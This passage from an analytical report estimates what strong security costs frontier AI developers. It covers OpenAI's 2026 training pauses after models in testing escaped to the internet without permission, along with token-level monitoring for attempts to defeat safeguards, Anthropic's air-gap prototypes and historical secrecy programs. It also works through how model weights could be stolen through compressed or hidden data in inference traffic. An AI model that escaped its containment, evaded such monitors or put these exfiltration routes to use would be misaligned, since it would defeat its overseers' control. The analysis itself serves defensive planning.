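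On August 7, OpenAI also decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, an ability the company classes as "Critical" in its safety policy. Work with Astra then had to meet the company's strictest controls. On August 18, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of workloads to environments that met the new standard, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

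The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the model came out six days later. Axios reports that a limited set of organizations got it first (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and Hall reports that Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later (*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

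Then another agent got out. On September 20, a model in testing reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training and running its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, reports that both resumed on October 1. (The story dates the incident to September 2, probably a misprint.)

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
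|---|---|
| July 20 | Stops frontier models on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet |
| Late July | Begins a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| August 18 | Still holds back its largest planned run and many other workloads |
| August 28 | Restarts the large run |
| September 1 | Still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations |
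| September 20–25 | Stops training and running its most capable models after a new escape |
| October 1 | Resumes both |

### How much time did OpenAI lose?

OpenAI had stopped work for the second time by September 25, but the published dates don't show exactly when, so that pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. Together, the two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for roughly 20 to 25 of the 73 days from July 20 to October 1, or 27 to 34 percent of the time. If there were no further pauses, that would be 5 to 7 percent of a full year.

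These percentages apply to one kind of training. They could overstate the loss to the company, because it used part of the time for smaller runs and tests it would have wanted anyway. They could also understate the loss, because some work stopped for much longer. The hold on the large run lasted four to five weeks if it began with the first pause.

Some of the small experiments waited even longer. One likely reason is that even a small workload takes engineering work to move to a stricter environment, so a company moves the most valuable ones first. The same could happen under SL5. A developer would find the engineers for its main training run, while a researcher with an unusual setup and a speculative idea might wait months or drop the idea.

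OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads early, which shortened their wait for a new environment. This is the obvious remedy for the worry that security would delay safety research more than other research. OpenAI hasn't published any comparison of how quickly safety researchers worked after the move.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release but doesn't say by how long. The delay was at most about 45 days, the time between July 20, when the incident came to light, and September 3, when the release began. It was that long only if Astra was ready for release in July. OpenAI spent some of that time on protections against customers using the model for hacking, which a company would need even if its own research were perfectly secure.

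OpenAI also held the large run because it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before training them further. A developer worried only about spies would not have needed to wait for that evidence, and OpenAI's account doesn't give enough detail to separate this delay from the one caused by security.

### "Great cost", with no amount

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't given a dollar figure. The closest available figure comes from outside experts, who told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Their estimate excludes the cost of rebuilding the research environment.

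Idle chips could easily cost more. Epoch AI's yearly cost figure for a gigawatt of computing works out to about $23 million a day. If the first pause had left 100 megawatts of equipment idle for two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $33 million. This is an illustration, since nobody outside the company knows how much equipment, if any, sat idle.

Even with the engineers' time added, the bill would probably be small for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. The delays probably mattered more, as in the example of the campus that opens a year late.

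### Paying for the same repair twice

The work OpenAI announced in August included stronger sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code, and more barriers between risky workloads and the internet, so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed vulnerable services that many jobs had shared and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access.

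A month later, the September escape exposed what OpenAI called "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The company stopped training again, closed the gap and tested the system further. By the time it announced in October that training had resumed, it had barred internet access for frontier training. Even then, two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organization METR, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Their findings are the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but they cover how well the defenses work, not how much the defenses cost or slow research.

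A developer aiming for SL5 will therefore probably have to make more repairs to its first attempt than OpenAI did. OpenAI was closing routes that its own models had found or might find. A state could combine such routes with bribed employees and altered hardware.

Other developers would not necessarily have to stop their research. OpenAI stopped because it found its old environment unsafe before the new one was ready. A company that built the new environment first could move its jobs over a few at a time while the others kept running. The pauses therefore mostly show how much research time a developer loses by tightening security late. IAPS's experts, who thought security was cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, would probably have expected this, though there is no planned move to compare with OpenAI's.

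### What monitoring adds

The monitoring has continued since the pauses ended. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

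OpenAI previously focused this kind of monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since August 7, it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored, though it varies a lot between workloads. This is the company's own figure, but it comes from a system in use at a frontier developer, which makes it better evidence than most of the numbers on lost computing power. It isn't 20 percent of all OpenAI's computing power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed how much of that total it monitors.

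The total cost depends on that share:

extra computing power = 0.20 × share of all computing power spent on monitored inference

| Share spent on monitored inference | Extra computing power needed | Work lost if the company can't add chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

The shares are hypothetical. The last row can't describe OpenAI today, because the rule excludes work that doesn't involve tools, as well as the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. But the share should rise as agents, which spend most of their time using tools, take over more of the research. OpenAI also runs a similar system on Astra for its customers.

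A single training run can slow down much more than the company as a whole. In reinforcement learning, only the model's attempts at tasks are inference. If those attempts use 70 percent of a run's computing power and all involve tools, monitoring adds 14 percent to the computing the run needs. The 90-day run from the earlier example would take about 103 days on the same chips, or about 117 if it also lost 12 percent of its speed to confidential computing. A developer that must guard against both spies and its own models would face both slowdowns.

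Staff also have to respond to the alarms. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the job if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI hasn't given a false-alarm rate for its research, but it has warned customers that the version in the released Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks by agents. Much automated research consists of such tasks. A false alarm that stops a job overnight could cost more than the computing power the monitor uses, especially if it leaves thousands of chips idle.

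### Containing models and stopping spies

OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models. Foreign spies would face some of the same obstacles, because both an escaped agent and a spy sending weights out of a research cluster need an outside connection. Of OpenAI's changes, barring internet access for frontier training comes closest to the air gap in the draft SL5 standard. But the standard would isolate the whole research network, including researchers' desks, while OpenAI has announced a restriction on training only.

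The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's measures included hardening the way it stored Astra's weights, which was aimed directly at theft. There is no public estimate of what this cost.

Monitoring does less against spies, because a detector that reads a model's internal activity might detect an intruder using the model to break into other systems, but not an employee copying the weights from storage. A developer needs separate records of who opens which files to catch that. The draft SL5 standard doesn't yet include specific measures against misbehaving models, so a budget based on it would leave out OpenAI's largest known recurring cost.

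OpenAI's account omits many of the most disputed parts of SL5, such as shielded buildings, escorts, stricter vetting and compartments between teams. It also doesn't give the pace of research after the move, which the slowdown formulas need. A researcher who lost two weeks in August and then worked at full speed would be much better off than one who lost no time in August but has worked 20 percent more slowly ever since.

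OpenAI also had reasons both to overstate and to understate the cost. Describing it as high after an embarrassing incident made the company look serious about safety. But the company was heading for a stock market listing and had reason not to alarm investors about delays to its next models. The dates on which training stopped and restarted deserve more weight than a phrase like "great cost" because they are harder to misrepresent.

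### Anthropic's controls from 2025

Anthropic started earlier and without an emergency. In May 2025 it adopted the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Unlike RAND's levels, Anthropic's depend on how dangerous a model is, but ASL-3 and SL3 call for defenses against roughly the same attackers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic had decided to prepare after its previous models came closer to the danger threshold. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it expected the first version to need improvement. It also kept the option of switching them off if a model turned out not to need them.

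The security half of ASL-3 includes two-person authorization and the controls on software and outgoing data described earlier. The other half is meant to stop customers from getting help with weapons. It includes classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers. In tests before release, Anthropic found that the classifiers added "only moderate compute overhead". That finding is of little use in a security budget, because the classifiers don't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

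Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 to its most powerful models in February 2026 and planned to keep the protections at least as strict. A company can evidently operate under SL3-type controls for a long time and stay among the leading developers. Nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have moved without them, because there is no otherwise identical company without the controls to compare it with. Its experience is also a poor guide to the effects of SL4 and SL5, which would disrupt research far more.

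Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. If Anthropic is right, preparing early saved it a few weeks of stopped training. But Anthropic is judging its own defenses, and Axios also reports that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Anthropic had also not moved its research into isolated networks, so it had not yet taken on the expense of that more demanding kind of security.

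### Anthropic's isolated prototypes

Anthropic has also tried to find out what that security would cost. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, lists several "moonshot" security projects that the company said in February 2026 it might take on. One was a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of its main working practices under extreme security. Others included a study of whether it could use confidential computing at every stage of research and a pilot in which even its own researchers would use models only through a controlled interface, without access to the raw weights.

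In April it chose the mock environment and one other project. The mock environment would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, to test their effect on productivity. The first phase would produce a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15.

Ten days before the study was due, Anthropic moved the deadline back four and a half months, to September 30. It wanted to use the people and money for a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. The delay suggests that security specialists are scarce even at a rich company, since Anthropic could otherwise have done the study and the improvements at the same time.

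Anthropic considers the first phase broadly complete. Its roadmap update of October 19, 2026 says it prototyped its main workflows and looked at which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It focused on building prototype environments and running workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost, rather than on matching physical security.

The update gives no figure for the slowdown, no price and no timeline. Anthropic describes the tests as a way to learn what productivity loss the workloads "will incur", so it may not have finished measuring. It also removes sensitive material from the public roadmap and gives the full version to its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic may therefore have a figure it hasn't published. It has fair reasons to keep some details from attackers, though a spy would learn very little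 from a single percentage.

If the tests mainly run computing jobs in isolation, any results that come out will show how much longer the jobs take and which software breaks without the internet. They won't include the delays of working in a secure building, so they would understate the burden of the full SL5 design. Early results could also overstate the burden of isolation itself, because staff would still be getting used to it.

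Anthropic has begun to put controls from its inventory into its working systems, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. These steps suggest that the prototypes didn't show the cost to be prohibitive everywhere, though Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the doubts about isolated networks that it expressed in May. The plan covers inference, which is an easier case than training, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could train new models in the same conditions.

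The second moonshot project was meant to detect sabotage. Anthropic built a system that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker could not secretly replace or alter the model. The prototype works on the systems that serve Anthropic's users. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't published the overhead, but a company short of chips probably wouldn't sign all that traffic if doing so took much computing power.

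Anthropic also plans closer monitoring. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI models search them for signs of trouble from human insiders or other models. This would serve some of the same purposes as OpenAI's system and monitor people more extensively. The plan has no published cost estimate, and OpenAI's 20 percent figure may not apply, because searching records can take much less computing power than inspecting every token.

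Anthropic now covers physical security under a separate goal. As it builds more of its own data centers, it has added protecting them to the list of improvements it wants mostly finished by July 2027. But it also thinks AI systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, Anthropic may have to decide, before it has tested the networks and the buildings together, how much of its research to isolate.

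## What do weapons programs show about secrecy and speed?

Two of the best-known secret weapons programs were also fast: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built the U-2 spy plane and the first stealth fighter. Supporters of strong AI security cite such programs as proof that secret work can move quickly. Skeptics cite participants who thought the secrecy had wasted a year or more. Both could be right, because nobody ran either program without the secrecy to compare. The estimates of lost time are participants' judgments, and the firmest measurements cover only how long the US government takes to vet people.

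### How Groves divided the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army from September 1942. His rule was that people should know only what their own jobs required. More than 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, and according to Borpujari (2021), its leaders kept most of them from knowing what it was for. The work was also divided among separate sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee extracted the explosive form of uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

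Groves argued in his memoir that the secrecy rule made people more efficient, rather than slowing them down, because it kept their minds on their own work. By his account, he had orders to finish the bomb as early as possible, and he told everyone to telephone him directly if anything threatened to delay it by even a day.

The historian Stanley Goldberg adds in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. This may be the better defense of secrecy, because if the factories set the pace, secrecy could delay a physicist's work by a month without delaying the bomb.

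But the rule also created dangers that nobody inside a compartment could see. The physicist Richard Feynman describes one at Oak Ridge in *Los Alamos From Below*. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had made sure the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that a far smaller amount can start a deadly reaction in solution, because water slows neutrons down. The plant's staff knew even less. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the problem when he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

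The Army wanted Feynman to give the plant safety rules without explaining the physics. He replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and a colonel took five minutes to agree. Engineers then redesigned the plant. Feynman told this story years later and for laughs, but it shows that secrecy can make work less safe, which a count of lost days would leave out.

### Open discussion behind a fence

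Los Alamos worked differently. Groves had wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but he backed down when many of the prospective recruits of its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, objected. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists inside the laboratory be able to talk freely, and in return he accepted tight controls on their contact with everyone else.

The US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that by June 1943, Los Alamos staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and nobody regulated conversation. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical work. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, though Los Alamos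 needed that information.

Security around the site was strict. A fence more than nine feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and another fence surrounded the town. Censors read the mail, and at first residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside the fences, people were careless with documents, and night patrols picked up about 30 unsecured ones a week.

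Los Alamos therefore illustrates the difference between two kinds of secrecy. Fences and mail censorship keep information from outsiders. They may make life miserable, but they still let colleagues compare results, which compartments prevent. After the war, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also had far fewer internal compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park, according to the history blog siginthistorian (2022). It vetted people when they joined, though it still gave extra protection to its most sensitive material.

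Feynman also gives the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of how secrecy affects speed. Young Army engineers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without being told what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work, the group finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

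Feynman credits the explanation for the ninefold gain, but other things had changed too. He had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the work, and the group began running two or three problems through the machines at once. The gain is far too large to attribute to lifting the secrecy alone. Still, the engineers came up with some of the improvements themselves, such as a way to correct an error without redoing the whole calculation. They could hardly have done that without knowing what the numbers represented.

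### What did the secrecy cost?

Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb was possible, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said it could have been ready in about the spring of 1944, "according to my best guess".

In Leviero's New York Times report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard argues that American scientists should have realized by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb, but they worked in separate groups and didn't put the facts together. He says British scientists, who were free to talk to each other, made the connection and told the US government in the middle of 1941.

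This accounts for about nine months, half of Szilard's figure. The late start on the idea also delayed the factories. Szilard also complained that security rules had kept Americans from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process, but the report gives no figure for the time lost. The nine months came before Groves took over, so they aren't evidence against his version of the rule. They do suggest that barriers between colleagues cause the most delay at the start, when nobody knows which facts belong together.

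Szilard did support some secrecy. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, places him at the center of the first arguments over nuclear secrecy, in 1939, when he wanted physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany. But withholding papers also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

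Neither man was a neutral witness. Groves had Szilard followed, and the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that in June 1943 Groves rejected his own security officials' advice to stop the surveillance, despite what he called the "barrenness of the results". He was still describing his trouble with Szilard in 1965, in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

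### Soviet spies got in anyway

In its 1951 report *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four people with access to atomic secrets had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Like Szilard's figure, which it matches by coincidence, this estimate is a judgment. The committee reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, its own program would have been at least 18 months further along.

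The committee's list of spies was also uncertain. It included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although the committee had not established that he passed on any information before he left. It left out Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist who had supplied data on the bomb's design.

The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. The British vouched for him and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. In 1944 he worked in New York on what became Oak Ridge's main method of separating uranium. That August he moved to Los Alamos, where he helped build the first bombs. He gave the Soviets detailed information on both the separation method and the bombs.

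Fuchs's case is the best argument against open discussion within a secure site. The one-compartment rule at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fifth level would have kept him from learning about both the uranium and the bomb. But he could still have betrayed whichever one he worked on, and the other would have lost a good theorist. Better vetting might have stopped him without restricting what his colleagues could discuss with each other.

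Compartmentalization did not reliably stop spying either. David Greenglass was an Army machinist, the kind of employee Groves had kept out of the colloquium. He still learned far more than his job required, according to the committee, and he testified that he had given the Soviets a diagram of the bomb.

### How the Skunk Works stayed fast

Lockheed's secret aircraft division shows that a program can be both secret and cheap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* reports that Lockheed's board approved $10 million for stealth in 1976. Two small demonstration aircraft began test flights in 1977. The F-117 fighter followed. Ben Rich, who led the division, says in the same magazine's *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"* that developing the fighter cost the Air Force less than $2 billion. The 59 production aircraft cost an average of $42.6 million each, which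 Rich considered a very good price for a fighter.

The F-117 was probably developed quickly for reasons other than secrecy. Rich pointed out that it used engines, flight computers and cockpit displays from existing aircraft. The division also kept its teams very small. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules*, the principles of the division's founder Kelly Johnson, call for restricting the number of people on a project "in an almost vicious manner", to 10 to 25 percent of the usual number. A small team has fewer people who can leak and fewer who need to coordinate, so this rule helps both security and speed. A frontier developer could copy it only for work that a small team can do.

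Gordon (1995), the president of the Skunk Works, told a government commission in *Point Paper Response to Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* that 90 percent of the division's work was classified. Most employees could not start until they had a final clearance, which took three to six months on average and sometimes a year. He complained that excessive classification kept programs from sharing technology, leaving them "reinventing the wheel".

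Many of Gordon's examples concern computers. The division had 1,200 classified systems. Some customers wouldn't let their storage devices be used for another agency's program, and the Skunk Works once had to destroy more than $300,000 worth of them. Gordon also thought that checking every new version of ordinary software for malicious code on every system would take an untenable amount of labor. The draft SL5 standard calls for similar screening, but a developer with one staging area could check a program once for everybody, with much better tools than he had.

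Gordon called the costs "exorbitant" but gave no total, and as a contractor he had an interest in lighter rules. He supported protecting real secrets and thought vetting and computer security were worth the money. His example of good practice was the Tier III Minus drone. Lockheed and the Pentagon's research agency settled early on what needed protection, and the aircraft rolled out nine months later.

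Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the work. *Development of the First Stealth Fighter* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes Rich's memoir, in which a federal safety inspector with the necessary clearance found 7,000 violations, including blocked doors and poor ventilation, that led to $2 million in fines. In the much larger B-2 bomber program, secrecy hid the cost from the public for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock* reports that some people thought this had damaged support for the plane once the price became known.

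### What the 1994 review found

Gordon was repeating complaints that an official review had already upheld. The Joint Security Commission examined the rules of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, and its *Executive Summary* describes a "bewildering array" of requirements on industry that were inconsistent and often contradictory.

The delays were largest in special access programs, which add their own restrictions to ordinary classification. The commission's chapter on *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* gives several examples:

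| Task | What contractors reported |
|---|---|
| Getting approval to share an existing secure facility, intelligence agencies | 48 to 72 hours |
| The same approval, special access programs | 4 to 6 months |
| Hosting security inspections | Inspectors on site for 99 of 210 working days |
| Renovating a building so that two US programs couldn't pick up each other's signals | $3 million instead of $1.5 million |

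These are individual contractors' accounts, probably chosen because their experiences were bad, so they don't show what a typical program lost. The difference between three days and six months is still informative, because the intelligence agencies also protected extremely sensitive material but had a common building standard and accepted one another's approvals. Much of the wait therefore came from how agencies ran the system rather than from the protection itself. A developer that certified its own buildings could avoid that wait, though it would still need time to build them. It might face the wait again if it entered a government partnership.

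The commission also thought some protection was unnecessary. It had no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States, and most known losses involved people with authorized access. It recommended against shielding equipment in the US from electronic eavesdropping unless there was specific evidence of a threat. The draft SL5 standard would have developers pay for shielding that this well-informed panel judged mostly wasteful. The shielding could still be justified, because a frontier model may be a more tempting target than the average contractor's office and nobody in 1994 had to worry about signals from an AI model.

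The Joint Security Commission's *Understanding Security Costs* put direct security costs at 0.5 to 1 percent of operating costs for unclassified programs, 1 to 3 percent for ordinary classified programs, and 3 to 10 percent for programs whose existence was secret. One manager estimated 40 percent. The commission admitted that "no one has a good handle on what security really costs". None of its figures includes the time employees spent waiting, and it suspected that such hidden costs were very large.

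### How long does a clearance take now?

In one of the commission's cases, a contractor wanted to move 170 people to a job for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already had clearances, but the agency insisted on processing them again and had finished 32 after six months. Accepting a vetted worker from elsewhere in the Pentagon now takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

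New clearances remain slow. ClearanceJobs reports these average times for contractors' employees in 2026:

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Earlier in the year, the government reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the increase doesn't prove that the system got slower. Government-wide averages are a poor substitute because they include many military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, also cites a December 2025 finding by congressional auditors that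 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate.

If a developer with 2,000 researchers hired 400 a year, and each new hire needed a Top Secret clearance that took 243 days, about 266 people would be waiting at any time. They could do other work in the meantime, but under the entry rule in the draft SL5 standard they could not sit at a desk on the protected network without an escort. AI research also moves fast enough that a project could change a lot before a new hire's clearance arrived.

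The wait could be shorter in practice. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work after a preliminary decision. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and people who start early may not be allowed to see secrets. AI companies would add little to the government's workload. It had more than 152,000 investigations pending in mid-2026, and 9,000 applicants from three developers would have increased that by 6 percent. The government could probably process these applicants first if it wanted to.

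### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The US government funded the Manhattan Project, which didn't have to sell products while it developed the bomb. Its scientists also couldn't leave for a competitor, as AI researchers easily can. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The same article cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came originally from China, and many of them might never pass a government background check. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign-born scientists, but it was willing to rely on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy.

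Stolen model weights would also be easier to use than stolen bomb designs were. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union needed factories and reactors, and it didn't test a bomb until 1949. A state could copy a model's weights over a network and run them as soon as it had enough chips. A single leak could therefore give away more than one could in the historical programs, and Groves's success in keeping most of his factories' details secret is weak evidence about whether a developer could protect a file.

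How often the work changes direction may matter most. Bombs and aircraft are built to a specification, and building them takes up much of the schedule. AI researchers change direction whenever an experiment surprises them, so they resemble the physicists of 1940 more than the factory workers of 1944. Barriers between colleagues therefore seem especially harmful to progress in AI. But if computing power limits a developer's progress, as the factories may have limited Groves, delays to individual researchers would slow the developer less.

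Los Alamos is a more useful guide than the overall speed of the Manhattan Project. Bandwidth caps and air gaps work like its fence, since they restrict what leaves without necessarily stopping researchers from talking to each other. They suit model weights, but they can't contain algorithmic secrets, which researchers carry in their heads, as Fuchs did. To protect those secrets, a developer has to trust its staff or limit what each person knows, and Szilard blamed such limits for the delay.

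The number of staff who would have to work in a secure facility is still in dispute. Nevo told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organization in a SCIF was "very, very far" from what SL5 required, because most research doesn't need direct access to a frontier model's weights. The draft SL5 standard's Red Zone rule, written a year later, covers every desk on the research network. If the final standard keeps that rule, a developer's ordinary researchers would work in conditions much closer to those at Los Alamos than Nevo described, though they could live off site.

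## Which protections are cheap, and which are expensive?

Model weights are much cheaper to protect than algorithmic secrets. Stealing a large model over a network requires moving terabytes of data, and a developer can make that slow without changing how most of its researchers work. But a thief may be able to steal a method by remembering a few lines of code, so to protect it a developer has to restrict what its own staff know, where they work and whom they talk to.

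### How a bandwidth cap buys time

A bandwidth cap sets a minimum time for copying the weights over the network:

minimum time = size of the weights ÷ cap

A developer that wants the theft of 10 terabytes of weights to take at least 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) has to cap outbound data at about 1.3 megabytes per second. Many home internet connections are faster than that.

A cap of about 111 gigabytes a day on data leaving the weight enclave is plenty for ordinary research. 1,000 researchers could each take out 111 megabytes a day, or some 18 million words of plain text. The cap becomes a burden when researchers want raw recordings of a model's internal activity. For a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full recording takes up 3.2 megabytes per token. Recording the answers to 3,000 questions, at 500 tokens each, would produce 4.8 terabytes.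 Moving that out of the enclave would take 43 days even if nobody else used the link, so researchers would have to summarize it inside.

AI agents could strain the cap too. If 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they would produce 2 megabytes per second. But the developer could keep most of that text, such as the agents' reasoning, inside the enclave.

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 2 percent, a 90-day theft succeeds 16 percent of the time and a three-day theft 94 percent of the time.

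A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive, so the developer needs guards and searches at the exits. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early and detailed case for these caps, Greenblatt suggests that maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He also points out that an intruder could secretly run the model inside the data center without taking the weights, which he considers less bad than losing them but still a serious problem.

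No one has published a price for a cap that would meet SL5. The devices should be a small expense because an enclave needs only a few exits. The cap may also force a developer to train each model at a single site, which would be a larger burden.

### Why a public service is harder to protect

A company can't set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. A service that sends out 40 megabytes of text per second sends about 3.5 terabytes a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would copy the 10-terabyte model in about three days.

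The 40-megabyte figure is illustrative but in a plausible range. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day. A reader commenting on the post suggests 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each large data center.

Three days is the worst case. It assumes that stolen data replaces every answer, which customers would notice. An attacker who could hide data in only 1 percent of the traffic would need 289 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to limit the hidden share. The method estimates the likelihood that the claimed model honestly produced each token, and uses this to calculate how much data even a skilled attacker could hide in normal answers.

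A developer can also compress its text inside the protected network and decompress it outside, which allows a tighter cap on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues shrank chat text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word. In a more extreme method they tried, a small model outside the network sends the protected model ten yes-or-no questions and then answers the customer, so only ten bits have to leave the network. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, so it isn't ready for paying customers.

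Attackers can compress a model too, and they can accept more damage than a company that has to run it efficiently, because they can repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss on a standard knowledge test. They think larger models might shrink by a factor of 100 or more, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing a restored model.

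The table shows how long it would take to steal the 10-terabyte model if the attacker could use all the outgoing traffic.

| Use | Cap, megabytes per second | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | 1.3 | 90 days | 5.6 days |
| Internal research, tighter cap | 0.08 | 3.9 years | 90 days |
| Customer service | 40 | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours |
| Customer service with compressed text | 4 | 29 days | 1.8 days |

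Internal research can work within the tighter cap, which still allows 1,000 researchers about 7 megabytes each per day, or more than a million words, but leaves much less room for images, recordings and agents. The customer-facing service can't restore the 90 days by compressing its text tenfold. It would have to rely on verification and quick detection, or offer its best model to far fewer customers.

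Smaller models make the cap less effective in the same way. At 1.3 megabytes per second, a 1-terabyte model would take nine days to copy out. Some companies customize a public model with a private add-on that can be as small as 10 megabytes, which would take eight seconds to copy out.

These problems make a cap less certain to protect the weights than the first calculation suggests, but it is still good value for internal research. In 2024, Greenblatt guessed that there was a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past a data center's physical security to take the weights, and a 60 percent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defense. He was considering a service with outside customers, which is the harder case, and said he wasn't a security expert. Anthropic was already using preliminary caps in May 2025 while serving customers, so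 a company can evidently operate with some version of them.

### Secrets that fit in a few kilobytes

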